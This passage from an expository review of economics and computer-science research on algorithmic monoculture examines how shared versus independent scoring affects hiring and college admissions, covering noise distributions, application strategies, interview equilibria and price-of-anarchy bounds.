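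The result concerns markets with many employers, and how many it takes depends on the noise. If errors are evenly spread, the highest of 25 has a standard deviation about an eighth that of a single error. If errors are Gaussian, the ratio is about half with 25 employers and still about a third with 1,000, so these markets improve only slowly as they grow.

### What applicants gain and lose

Peng and Garg's theorem about applicants has three parts.

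- Every applicant is at least as likely to get their first choice under a shared score as under separate scores, and many are strictly more likely. An applicant gets their first choice if their score there exceeds the cutoff, and the cutoff is lower under a shared score.
- Under a shared score, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, since anyone who clears the cutoff has offers from every employer. No other way of filling the places could give the successful applicants a better average position on their own lists.
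- With maximum-concentrating noise and enough employers, there is a group of good applicants who are less likely to get a job under a shared score. In the example this group is everybody with a true value between 0.5 and 1.

The comparison of first choices assumes that shared and separate scores have equally large errors. If the shared score were very noisy and each employer's own score were perfect, the best applicants would be more likely to get their first choice under separate scores.

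In the example with 25 employers, the lower half of applicants gains from a shared score. With a shared score, an applicant with a true value of 0.4 has a 40% chance of the best job on their list, and without it they would have no chance of any job. Applicants at the very top also gain, because they get a job either way and are more likely to get the one they want. Most of the upper half face a trade-off between the chance of a job and the chance of the preferred job.

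Whether an applicant does better under the shared score or separate scores depends on how much they value jobs other than their first choice. Suppose a first-choice job is worth 1 to an applicant and no job is worth 0. An applicant with a true value of 0.6 has an average payoff of 0.6 under the shared score. Under separate scores, they have a 14% chance of getting their first choice and an 84% chance of getting some other job, so they do better if those other jobs are worth more than 0.55 on average. This threshold is 0.79 for an applicant with a true value of 0.5, who would usually have to go far down their list, and 0.70 for one with a true value of 0.8.

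This calculation treats a gamble as worth its average. Someone who dreads having no income would accept a worse job to avoid a 40% risk of getting nothing, and would prefer separate scores even if the other jobs were worth less than 0.55. Peng and Garg make the same point about risk aversion, so they don't claim that every applicant is better off under a shared score.

Half of the applicants get a job whether they are rated by one shared score or 25 separate scores. Everyone who gets a job gets their first choice under the shared score, compared with only 29% under separate scores. If a job is equally valuable whoever gets it, applicants as a group are better off under the shared score.

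But the position of a job on the applicant's list is a crude measure of welfare. It doesn't show whether the first choice is much better than the fifth or barely better. The model also has no wages, so employers get all the benefit of better hires, whereas in a real market workers might get some of it as higher pay. Nor does the measure account for need, since a place counts the same whether it goes to someone with savings and other options or to someone with neither.

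Castera and colleagues show that the effects on cutoffs and first choices also appear when scores are only partly shared. As scores at different colleges become more correlated, cutoffs fall and more students get their first choice. They prove this for any two colleges, and for more than two if the colleges have equal capacities and students' preferences are evenly spread. Without those conditions, the result can fail. In their simulations of three colleges, at least one cutoff rose over part of the range of correlations in 38 of 324 cases. This happened when one college had far more places than the others and less demand for them, and the rise was tiny compared with the overall fall.

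### When applicants want the same jobs

Random tastes are unrealistic, since some employers pay more or have better reputations. Peng and Garg therefore ran simulations in which applicants' tastes overlap. Each applicant's preference for an employer combined the employer's general quality, which was the same for all applicants, with a penalty for distance and a random personal element. They varied the weights on quality and distance from 0 to 20. Each simulated market had 1,000 applicants and 10 employers with 50 openings each, with Gaussian noise in the scores, and they averaged the results of 100 markets for each setting.

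At every setting, employers hired better applicants with separate scores, but the applicants who were hired got jobs higher on their lists with a shared score. The quality of hires hardly depended on applicants' preferences. But as applicants agreed more about which employers were best, fewer got their first choice with either kind of scoring.

A shared score loses its advantage for applicants if they all have the same tastes. Ten employers with 50 openings each would fill 50 places that everybody ranks first, 50 that everybody ranks second, and so on. Hired applicants would get, on average, a job ranked 5.5 on their list, however the employers scored them. A shared score helps applicants as a group by letting them take jobs they like more than others do, so the benefit is largest where people want different things, such as jobs in different towns.

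The model also assumes that employers want the same things from applicants. If one employer needs a patient teacher and another a fast programmer, a single score may ignore the strengths that matter to each. Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more harm in such a market, but they leave the question to future work. They also leave out bias. If a shared model underrates a group of applicants, those applicants face the same disadvantage at every employer, and the theorems about random errors don't cover this.

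### Noise with a long tail

The finding that separate scores select the best applicants depends on the kind of noise in the scores. Peng and Garg (2024) show in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that with a different kind of noise, hiring in a large market is random.

This happens with *long-tailed* noise, where extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. The formal condition is that for any fixed amount *d*,

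Pr(*X* > *x* + *d* | *X* > *x*) → 1 as *x* grows.

An error that exceeds a very high threshold almost certainly exceeds it by at least *d*. With many employers, each applicant has many chances of an enormous error, so the cutoffs rise until only people with such errors clear them. A difference in true value then hardly matters, because an error big enough to get an excellent applicant over the cutoff would almost certainly have been big enough for a poor one.

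This can happen quickly, as an example with the same true values and number of openings shows. Suppose errors follow a Pareto distribution in which an error exceeds *x* with probability (0.3/*x*)², for any *x* above 0.3. About 9% of errors then exceed 1, and 1% exceed 3.

| | Shared score | 25 separate scores | 1,000 separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job, true value 0.2 | 14% | 39% | 48% |
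| Chance of a job, true value 0.8 | 100% | 61% | 52% |
| Average true value of hires | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Here the shared score is better for employers, and the applicants hurt by separate scoring are the strong ones. They lose both their near-certainty of a job and their good chance of the job they want. A pure lottery would give an average true value of 0.5.

Peng and Garg compare the market to someone who judges students by their best test result instead of their average. The average of many tests ranks students correctly for almost any kind of noise. The best result also ranks them correctly if luck raises every student's best result by about the same amount. But if a few students get exceptionally lucky results, ranking by best result mostly picks out those students.

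Both theorems hold whatever applicants' preferences are, and employers can differ in size as long as none has a disproportionate share of the places. Similar results hold for a large group of employers who share the same preferences within a market where other employers have different ones. In a simulated market with two such groups of 20 colleges, the outcome was almost the same as under perfect information when errors were evenly spread, and close to a random draw when errors followed a Pareto distribution.

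The exponential and Gumbel distributions, which made sharing irrelevant to employers in the two-employer game, lie between these two cases. Gumbel noise has the same effect here, because the highest of *m* Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single error, shifted upwards by a constant. The cutoff rises by that constant, so every applicant has exactly the same chance of a job as under the shared score. Applicants are still more likely to get their first choice when employers share a score, so with Gumbel noise sharing helps applicants without hurting employers.

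Who gets a place in a real market depends on how often assessors greatly overrate applicants. A test with a maximum mark limits the size of its errors, so its noise is maximum concentrating, but that guarantees something only about markets with very large numbers of employers. If a test very occasionally gives a poor applicant full marks, those errors may decide many of the places in a market with 25 employers.

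Peng and Garg also made the comparison with trained models instead of invented noise. They used census data on residents of Texas in 2018 and treated people who earned more than $50,000 as the applicants worth hiring. This is a toy task that doesn't measure who is employable. They had ten facts about each person and trained a simple prediction model on each of the 45 possible pairs of facts. They kept the 20 most accurate models and drew 50 random sets of five with similar accuracy. Five employers with 1,000 openings each then either all used the same model from a set or each used a different one.

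In Texas, employers using different models made better hires than employers sharing even the best of the five models in 47 of the 50 sets. In California, this was true in only 19 sets, though different models beat the average of the five shared models in 44. Which comparison matters depends on whether employers can tell which model is best. If they can, they would share that one, and in California they would usually hire at least as well as with five different models. In both states, applicants who were hired got jobs higher on their lists under a shared model in all 50 sets.

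Peng and Garg suggest that the California errors may not have been maximum concentrating. Another likely reason is that the models' errors were probably not independent, since the models learned from the same people and some used overlapping pairs of facts.

### When the number of places is not fixed

Peng and Garg argue that when the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many, contrary to the common worry that it will shut more people out of every opportunity. Castera and colleagues prove the same for every level of correlation between scores, provided that places are scarce and applicants would accept any college.

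If students list only a few colleges, a student can end up without a place even though a college they didn't list would have taken them. The number left out can then depend on how strongly the scores are correlated, and research on school lotteries finds that it does.

The argument also fails if decision-makers accept everyone above a fixed bar instead of filling a fixed number of places, as lenders may. Suppose five lenders each refuse 40% of applicants, and every applicant tries all five. Under a shared score, all five refuse the same 40%. If the five decisions were statistically independent, about 1% of applicants (0.4⁵) would be refused by all five, a share called the independence baseline.

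Comparing 40% with 1% exaggerates the effect of a shared score, because separate lenders would still be judging the same borrowers. Take the earlier example, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and separate errors of up to 0.5 in either direction. Each lender refuses 40% of borrowers if its bar is about 0.39. One lender then refuses a borrower with true value *v* with probability 0.894 − *v*, or 0 if that is negative, and all five refuse with that probability raised to the fifth power. The average over all borrowers is 0.894⁶/6, or 8.5%, so systemic rejection is about five times as common under a shared score, not forty.

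The chance that all five lenders refuse a good borrower, with a true value of 0.8, is 9.4% under the shared score and less than one in 100,000 under separate scores. If all five refuse because of the shared score, the borrower is mistakenly shut out of credit and no one else gets the loan instead.

But many more weak borrowers also get loans under separate scores. Someone with a true value of 0.1 gets a loan from at least one lender 68% of the time with separate scores and 21% of the time with the shared one. The lender that approves them is usually the one that overrated them most, and a loan they can't repay may hurt both sides. Lenders who noticed these losses would raise their cutoffs. If they raised them until only 60% of applicants could get a loan, as many people would be excluded as under the shared score, and the two ways of scoring would again differ only in whom they exclude.

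## What applying widely is worth

In the market with 25 employers, every applicant applied to all of them. Real applicants choose how many applications to send, and how much each one helps depends on how employers score applicants.

### One score or a new one each time

Peng and Garg extend their large-market model by limiting each applicant to *k* employers. *k* varies between applicants for reasons unrelated to their true value, and each applies to the *k* employers they like best. All employers still have the same cutoff.

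Their third theorem is about the chance of getting any job. Under a shared score, this chance doesn't depend on *k*, since either every employer makes an offer or none does. Under separate scores, the chance is 1 − *F*(cutoff − *v*)*ᵏ*, which rises with *k* because each application brings a new error. It stays constant only for applicants so weak that no error could lift them over the cutoff, or so strong that no error could drop them below it.

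Applying to one's favourites is also the best strategy in this model. With equal cutoffs, an applicant who replaced a favourite with a less preferred employer would have no better odds of an offer.

In the example with evenly spread noise, the cutoff under separate scores is 0.96 if everyone applies to all 25 employers. An applicant with a true value of 0.6 needs an error above about 0.36 to clear it, and since errors run evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, that happens 14% of the time. Suppose that this applicant, unlike everyone else, sends fewer than 25 applications:

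| Applications sent | Shared score, true value 0.6 | Separate scores, true value 0.4 | Separate, 0.5 | Separate, 0.6 | Separate, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 4% | 14% | 34% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% | 18% | 53% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 32% | 77% | 98% |
| 25 | 60% | 0% | 62% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Under separate scores, an applicant with a true value of 0.6 has to send seven applications to have a better chance of getting a job than one application gives under a shared score. An applicant with a true value of 0.4 can't get a job under separate scores, no matter how many applications they send.

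### If everyone applies once

If every applicant instead applies only to their favourite employer, each has only one score, so it doesn't matter whether another employer would have given them the same one. The cutoff is 0.5 and each applicant's chance of a job is the same in both regimes. Everyone who gets a job gets their first choice.

The two regimes differ only when people apply more than once. Under separate scores, outcomes depend on how many scores each applicant collects, not on how many employers there are. The earlier figures for markets with two or five employers therefore also describe a market with 25 employers in which everyone applies to two or five of them. If everyone sends ten applications, the average true value of the hires rises from 0.667 to 0.743, and the share of all applicants who get their first choice falls from 50% to 17%. Increasing this to 25 applications each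 adds less than 0.01 to the average value of hires. Applying widely under separate scores therefore improves selection but also leaves hires in jobs they like less.

### What one applicant gains and what all of them gain

Under separate scores, an applicant's chances depend on how many applications other people send, because that sets the cutoff. For an applicant with a true value of 0.6:

| | Everyone else sends 1 | Everyone else sends 5 | Everyone else sends 25 |
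|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant sends 1 | 60% | 27% | 14% |
| Applicant sends 5 | 99% | 79% | 53% |
| Applicant sends 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

The chance of getting a job rises steeply down each column, which is the private return to applying more. It falls along each row as the cutoff rises. If everyone moves together from one application to 5 and then to 25, this applicant's chance rises from 60% to 79% to 98%, but the chance for an applicant with a true value of 0.4 falls from 40% to 29% to zero. Half of all applicants get a job in every case, so applicants as a group get no more jobs from the extra applications, yet they bear the burden of making them.

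Applicants still have a reason to keep applying. When everyone sends one application, an applicant with a 60% chance of a job can raise it to 84% by sending a second. Peng and Garg see a risk that competition will force everyone to apply as often as they can, even when applicants overall are no better off. The gain from an extra application shrinks as everyone sends more. When everyone sends 25, the last one adds only 0.4 percentage points for an applicant with a true value of 0.6, and 1.5 points for one at 0.5. How many applications people end up sending depends on what each one costs. Under a shared score with equal cutoffs, a second application does not improve anyone's chance of a job, so there is no pressure to send more than one.

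When applicants compete by applying more widely, employers get better hires and strong applicants are less likely to end up without a job, but the burden falls mostly on applicants who don't benefit.

Labour-market data look much like this at first sight. *Job Applications and Labor Market Flows* (Birinci, See and Wee, 2021) reports that the median worker's number of applications doubled from three to six between the 1980s and 2013–2017, while the rate at which people left unemployment hardly changed. In the published version, Birinci and colleagues (2025) argue that extra applications raise the chance of a good match rather than the chance of finding a job. When people apply more widely, firms invest more in working out who suits them, and the people they hire stay longer. Congestion and workers' choosiness about offers hold the job-finding rate down. In Peng and Garg's model, by contrast,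 wider applying leaves the people who are hired in jobs they like less. Workers in Birinci and colleagues' model choose among jobs that suit them to different degrees, so a better match can benefit both worker and firm.

More recent figures show that applications are still rising. Axios (2026) reports that recruiters process about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. According to Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026), the class of 2026 submitted 23 applications per full-time job, up from 20.8 for the class of 2025 and 11 for the class of 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that applications sent through LinkedIn rose more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools.

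The number of applications per job or per hire is weak evidence of how many each person sends, since it also rises when there are fewer openings or more job seekers. Surveys are more direct. Nearly half of the job seekers surveyed by Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, said they were sending more applications than the year before. In a poll by the recruitment firm Hays, 32% said they applied for more roles because of generative AI, and 48% reported no change in how they searched. If AI makes applying nearly effortless, one would expect the number of applications per person to rise further before levelling off.

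### When some people apply more than others

So far, only one applicant has sent a different number of applications from everyone else. Suppose now that the number varies across the whole market, with every number from 1 to 25 equally common. The cutoff under separate scores is then about 0.89. An applicant with a true value of 0.8 who sends one application gets a job 41% of the time, while an applicant with a true value of 0.5 who sends 25 gets one 95% of the time.

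Employers lose too, because they can no longer tell good applicants from persistent ones. The average true value of hires is 0.731, compared with 0.749 when everyone applies everywhere. That is still well above the 0.667 under a shared score, which doesn't change with the number of applications. In this example, differences in how widely people apply remove about a fifth of the advantage of separate scores.

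Peng and Garg tested this in simulated markets where applicants' tastes overlapped, letting each applicant send between one and ten applications. They compared the job chances of people who could send six or more with those of people who could send five or fewer. At every setting they tried, the gap was wider under separate scores than under a shared one. The fall in the quality of hires, relative to a market where everyone applies everywhere, was also larger under separate scores. Both results held whether applicants chose their favourite employers or picked employers at random. Neither strategy is necessarily the best one, and nobody has worked out in general how applicants should respond to one another when tastes overlap.

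Their concern comes from college admissions, where applying costs money. Kim, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *First-year applications per applicant*, analysed 1.2 million people who applied through the Common App, a platform that US colleges share, in the 2021–22 season. The average applicant sent 6.22 applications and the median applicant five, but the most common number was one. About 7% sent 15 or more, and the platform allowed no more than 20. These heavy applicants differed from those who sent fewer than five:

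| | Fewer than 5 applications | 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a private high school | 8% | 20% |
| Received a Common App fee waiver | 22% | 47% |
| Citizens of another country | 9% | 23% |
| Average SAT or equivalent score, among those reporting one | 1224 | 1356 |

Peng and Garg cite the private-school figure as a sign that richer students get more chances. But fee waivers, which go to low-income students, are also more than twice as common among heavy applicants. Kim and colleagues suggest that a waiver removes a financial reason not to apply. So the students who get the fewest chances may be those who neither attend a private school nor qualify for a waiver, although the data don't settle this.

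In Peng and Garg's model, the number of applications someone submits is unrelated to their true value. On the Common App, students with higher test scores apply to more colleges, so some of the advantage of applying widely goes to people colleges would want to admit anyway. Employers' and colleges' losses from worse selection are therefore probably smaller than the model implies.

Students have also kept submitting more applications. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, put the average at 7.06 per student, up from 6.79 a year earlier and 49% higher than in 2016–17. Part of this increase may reflect the growth of the platform, which had 701 member institutions in 2016–17 and 1,146 in 2025–26.

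### Applying to a range of places

The advice to send only one application when employers share a score depends on all employers having the same cutoff. If applicants agree about which employers are best, the popular ones have higher cutoffs, and a second application can help a great deal.

Suppose the true values and noise are as before, but there are only two employers, each with room for a quarter of the applicants, and everyone prefers the same one. Under a shared score, the popular employer's cutoff is about 0.79 and the other's is 0.5. An applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 31% chance of a job by applying only to the popular employer and a 60% chance by applying to both. Adding ten employers with a cutoff of 0.79 instead would leave the chance at 31%. Under a shared score, applicants therefore benefit from applying to employers that differ in how selective they are.

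*Simultaneous Search* (Chade and Smith, 2006) shows how an applicant can build the best list of colleges when admissions decisions are independent, meaning that rejection by one college has no bearing on the next. She starts with the college that has the highest expected payoff (its worth to her times her chance of getting in), then keeps adding whichever college improves the list most, and stops when the improvement is smaller than the cost of applying. Each addition improves the list less than the one before. She never includes a college merely because it is easy to get into, so the list contains no "safety schools" in the usual sense.

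College counsellors recommend safety schools all the same. Ali and Shorrer (2025), in *Hedging When Applying*, showed that they make sense once decisions are correlated. In the clearest case, every college uses one common score, which the applicant doesn't know when she applies, and each college has its own cutoff. An example from an earlier draft, Ali and Shorrer's *The College Portfolio Problem* (2021), has a score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

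| College | Worth to the applicant | Cutoff | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Match | 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

If she can apply to only one college, she should choose the match, which is worth 0.225 on average, just ahead of the reach at 0.22 and the safety at 0.219. Now let her apply to two, and compare a common score with independent decisions that have the same chances of admission:

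| Two applications | Average payoff, common score | Average payoff, independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and match | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| Reach and safety | 0.384 | 0.391 |
| Match and safety | 0.319 | 0.334 |

If the colleges decide independently, the best pair to apply to is the reach and the match, as Chade and Smith's procedure would find. If they use the common score, the best pair is the reach and the safety, which leaves out the match even though it is the best single choice.

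This is because her second choice matters only if the reach rejects her, which under a common score means her score is below 0.78. That lowers her chance at the match from 50% to 36%, but her chance at the safety only from 87.5% to 84%. Having the safety as a fallback also makes applying to the reach less risky. Ali and Shorrer prove more generally that as applying gets cheaper and the list grows, it expands to include both more selective and safer colleges.

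Chade and Smith recognized that their result fails under perfect correlation. Suppose two colleges always make the same decision and a third, less attractive one is easier to get into. An applicant who can apply to two should choose the better of the first two and the third. Applying to both of the first two would not improve the chance of admission, even if each has a higher expected payoff than the third.

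Some admission systems ask applicants to do something close to this. In the UK, as Ali and Shorrer describe, students apply to at most five universities and receive offers that depend on later exam results. They then name one offer as their first choice and another as insurance. But people are not naturally good at this. In *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020) gave participants school-choice problems with real payoffs, in which schools either ranked students by a common priority or assessed them independently. Participants made markedly worse choices under the common priority. They aimed too high and left out attractive safe options, partly because they ignored the correlation between schools' decisions.

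A mixed list can make sense under separate scores too. Chade and Smith's independence holds when colleges' errors are unrelated and the applicant knows how good she is, but most applicants don't know this. Suppose an applicant in the market with 25 employers thinks their true value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Their first application has a 19% chance of success. After ten rejections, 0.8 looks very unlikely, and the eleventh application has a chance of under 5%. The employers' errors are still independent, but the applicant has learned something about the quality that all the employers are trying to measure.

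Under a common score, a rejection is so informative that applicants benefit from waiting for it before applying elsewhere. Ali and Shorrer show that if applicants can apply one at a time and keep any offers they get, two applications are worth as much as the best three sent together, and three as much as the best seven. The applicant starts in the middle and moves up or down after each answer, halving the remaining range. Few real markets give applicants that much time, but someone who can stagger a job search would do better to start with an employer between the most and least selective.

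### When scores are partly shared

A simple formula shows what applying widely is worth when scores are only partly shared. Suppose that each employer accepts a given applicant with probability *p*. With probability *q*, all the employers she approaches go by one score, so her applications stand or fall together. Otherwise they judge her separately. Her chance of at least one offer from *k* applications is

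*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Probability that one score decides everything | 1 application | 5 | 10 | 25 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 89% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 55% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 32% | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each application after the first raises the chance of success by 1 − *q* times as much as it would if scores were fully separate. That chance can never exceed 1 − *q*(1 − *p*). At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2, an applicant who sends hundreds of applications still gets nothing 40% of the time. In the table, *p* is fixed for a single applicant, but if everybody applies more and the number of places stays the same, *p* falls.

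Ali and Shorrer treat partial sharing differently, by giving every school its own score that mixes a common part with a separate part. A weight ρ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the common part counts:

*sᵢ* = ρ*s* + √(1 − ρ²) ε*ᵢ*.

Here *s* is common to all schools and ε*ᵢ* is specific to school *i*. If ρ is above zero, however small, and schools come in finely graded levels of selectivity, every best list of two or more schools includes a reach and a safety. Applying to several equally selective schools is useful again, because part of each score is specific to that school. Ali and Shorrer prove in their *Supplemental Appendix to Hedging When Applying* that very long lists contain many schools of the most selective type and many of the least selective type worth attending. An applicant whom many schools have already rejected has reason to suspect that the common part of her score is low,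 and only the least selective schools remain a good bet.

The first formula can understate an applicant's chance of an offer when one vendor serves only some employers. If each employer independently has a 50% chance of being the vendor's client, and *p* is still 0.2, ten applications bring at least one offer 72% of the time, compared with 55% in the table. Twenty-five applications bring one 94% of the time, compared with 60%. About five of the ten applications go to the vendor's clients and count as a single try, while the other five each count separately. An applicant who knew which employers were clients could send one of her ten applications to a client and nine to other employers. She would then have an 89% chance of an offer, the same as if no employers shared a score.

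## How employers can respond to a shared score

Applicants can adapt to a shared score by applying to employers with different cutoffs. Employers can adapt too, but the models so far include few of their decisions. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's game, employers choose only which ranking to use, and in Peng and Garg's market they choose nothing. Real employers also decide whom to interview, whose scores to buy and whether to combine their information with their rivals'.

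### When everyone interviews the same people

Employers can interview only a small fraction of applicants. According to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, applications for entry-level positions have nearly tripled since 2022. If all employers interview only the same top scorers, most employers will lose those candidates to rivals and be left with unfilled positions.

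Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026) model this problem in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. *N* employers see the same score *s* for each applicant, which is the probability that the applicant passes an interview. Each employer can interview a share *c* of all applicants. All employers choose at once whom to interview, make an offer to everyone who passes, and get no second round. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random. Each employer wants as many hires as possible and values everyone who passes equally.

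An interview is worth less to an employer when other employers also interview the same person. When *n* employers interview an applicant, each has probability *s* of approving them. If the employers would all reach the same verdict, each hires the applicant with probability *s*/*n*. If their verdicts are independent, the probability is (1 − (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*)/*n*.

Suppose two employers can each interview 20% of applicants, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both employers would reach the same verdict on anyone. Naive employers both interview everyone above 0.8, and 18% of applicants get jobs. If they instead divide the people above 0.6 between them, 32% get jobs. Neither employer then wants to change its list, because each person on it has at least a 0.6 probability of becoming a hire, while the best applicant on the rival's list would have at most a 0.5 probability. This is a *Nash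 equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

In equilibrium, an employer may interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth, because its rivals are already interviewing applicants in that group.

The gain from avoiding rivals grows with the number of employers. The next table shows the model's results for employers that can each interview 10% of applicants, again with evenly spread scores and identical verdicts. The last column shows what a planner could achieve by assigning all the interviews. Where the model has several equilibria, the table shows the one with the fewest hires.

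| Employers | Applicants hired, naive employers | Applicants hired, equilibrium | Applicants hired, planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 9.5% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 49.9% | 50.0% |

Naive employers all interview the same tenth of applicants, so adding employers does not increase the number of applicants hired. No arrangement can get more than half of the applicants hired, because the average applicant passes an interview half the time.

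Baek and colleagues use two ratios to measure the losses. The *price of naive selection* is the number of hires in equilibrium divided by the number under naive selection. With 25 employers in the table, it is 5.1. If scores are evenly spread and verdicts are identical, it approaches 1/(*c*(2 − *c*)) as the number of employers grows, which is 5.3 for *c* = 0.1. If verdicts are independent, it approaches 1/*c*, or 10, because almost everyone eventually passes an interview somewhere. If the number of employers stays fixed at *N*, the ratio approaches *N* as each employer can interview fewer people.

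The *price of anarchy* is the best possible result divided by the result in equilibrium. It is 1.125 with ten employers in the table and 1.03 with 25, and it approaches 1 as the number of employers grows or their interview capacity shrinks. It stayed below 1.15 in every case Baek and colleagues calculated. Employers who pursue their own interests therefore waste few interviews, as long as they know where their rivals are looking.

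With ten employers, 90.5% of applicants go without a job if employers are naive, compared with 55.6% in equilibrium. An applicant with a score of 0.8 gets no interview from naive employers, whose cutoff is 0.9, but in equilibrium gets two interviews and has an 80% chance of a job. Peng and Garg's finding that sharing a score doesn't change how many people are left out assumes that employers fill all their places. When employers have only one round of interviews, the number left out depends on how they use the score.

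An applicant with a score of 0.95 has a 95% chance of a job either way, but would have ten offers from naive employers and only two in equilibrium. Having fewer offers doesn't hurt applicants in the model, where they don't mind which employer they join. In a market where they do, the strongest applicants would lose some of the choice that a shared score gives them.

If verdicts are independent, applicants in large markets who get any interviews all get nearly the same number. An applicant with a score of 0.5 and four interviews gets two offers on average, so each employer that makes an offer competes with about one other. An applicant with four interviews who is certain to pass gets four offers, so each employer has three rivals.

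Employers also need fewer interviews if they avoid applicants their rivals interview. Ten naive employers must each interview 10% of applicants to hire 9.5% between them, but they could hire just as many people by each interviewing a different 1%. Baek and colleagues prove that *N* employers can cut interviews by a factor of *N* in this way, as long as they want to hire no more people in total than they would by interviewing every applicant with a score above 0.5 once.

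Employers have even more reason to avoid rivals if applicants agree that some employers are better. The less popular employers gain little from interviewing people who will turn them down, so they interview applicants with lower scores. One simulation had ten popular and five less popular employers, each able to interview 10% of applicants and reaching independent verdicts. In equilibrium, 61% of applicants got jobs, compared with 55% when all 15 employers were equally popular. Applicants with scores between 0.24 and 0.42 got more interviews than under equal popularity, and those with scores above 0.76 got fewer.

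### How an employer could know where its rivals are looking

To choose well, an employer needs both numbers in the formula, and the vendor's software shows only *s*. The employer could try to estimate *n* from its own records, since applicants who often turn down its offers probably have other offers. But this takes a lot of data. If an employer would hire 10% of the people it interviews from one group of applicants and 15% from another, it would have to interview 254 people from each group to have a 95% chance of identifying the better one. Even if the rates were 50% and 70%, it would need 24 interviews in each group for a 90% chance. Rivals running the same kind of experiment would also change the rates while the employer was measuring them.

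The vendor, however, knows which applicants each of its clients has selected. Baek and colleagues show that if employers had this information and limited interview capacity, the market could reach an equilibrium after each employer had chosen once, in turn, even if each assumed that no other employer would choose after it. They conclude that a hiring platform may be of limited use if it can't share such information. Personalized scores can also spread employers out by directing each client to different applicants.

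Employers may also unintentionally avoid competing for the same applicants. If two employers prefer graduates of different colleges, they can interview different people with the same score of 0.6.

The model probably exaggerates the damage from naive hiring because its employers can't go back to the list when their first choices decline, as real employers usually can. Real markets therefore lie somewhere between a single round of interviews and the stable matching in Peng and Garg's model. The model also assumes that everyone who passes is equally valuable, which suits an employer with many similar junior openings better than one looking for a chief executive.

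### Choosing different information

Employers can also avoid competing for the same applicants by judging them on different grounds. In the hiring example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, two firms each have openings for a quarter of the applicants, and half of the applicants are highly productive. An AI agent at each firm can read either the applicants' CVs or their cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents read the same documents, 69% of the hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads cover letters.

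When the firms read different documents instead of the same ones, a highly productive applicant's chance of a job rises from 69% to 73%, and everyone else's falls from 31% to 27%. But only about 63% of successful applicants then get their first choice, whereas all of them do when the firms read the same documents.

Both firms want to differ, but neither knows what the other will read. If each tossed a coin, they would make the same choice half the time. Two copies of the same AI agent might do so more often, and *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested how well language models avoid this. Humans and language models answered open questions, such as naming a city, and in one condition earned a reward for giving a different answer from their partner. In that condition, humans still gave the same answer 4% of the time, and copies of the same language model did so 27% of the time.

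The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. They did better when told to write a long list of answers and choose one at random, or when run at a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Humans still did better than the models at every temperature tested. Naming cities is very different from screening applicants, but an employer that uses an AI agent to find overlooked candidates has some reason to worry that its rivals' agents will find the same ones.

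### The price of anarchy when employers choose their rankings

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's game, letting employers choose their own rankings lowered the quality of hires. Kleinberg and colleagues asked how much lower it can get with any number of employers and rankings, where some rankings are private and others are available to several employers. Employers hire in a random order, as in the original game, but every candidate is worth at least zero.

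The main result is that the price of anarchy is at most 2, meaning that the employers' hires in equilibrium are worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of rankings. This requires every ranking to satisfy *stochastic consistency*. Given the positions of all the other candidates, the ranking must be at least as likely to put the remaining two in the right order as in the wrong one. Mallows rankings and rankings from scores with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise all satisfy this condition.

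The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, employer by employer. Each comparison depends on whether, in the equilibrium, an employer earlier in the order has already hired the person this employer would hire in the best arrangement.

- If the people already hired account for at least half of the value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium contains at least half of that value, because these people all have jobs in it.
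- Otherwise, more than half of the value belongs to people who are still free when their employer's turn comes. Each employer could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, and would then hire that person or someone higher on the list, who is on average at least as good. In equilibrium no employer gains by switching, so the employers must already be getting at least that much between them.

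A simple case shows how the loss can approach a half. Ten employers choose between two shared rankings of 1,024 candidates. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. The first ranking always puts the best candidate on top and orders the rest at random. The second always puts the two good candidates at random positions in the top ten.

If all ten employers use the second ranking, they hire the first ten people on it, including both good candidates, for a total value of 1.8. If all use the first ranking, the total is barely more than 1. Yet everyone using the first ranking is an equilibrium. Each employer then has a one-in-ten chance of choosing first, which guarantees it the best candidate. That chance is worth 0.1, while switching alone to the second ranking would be worth about 0.098.

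Ten people get jobs either way, so the candidates as a group are no worse off. But the candidate worth 0.8 is certain to get a job if every employer uses the second ranking and has less than a 1% chance if every employer uses the first. A bound on the quality of hires therefore doesn't protect individual candidates like this one.

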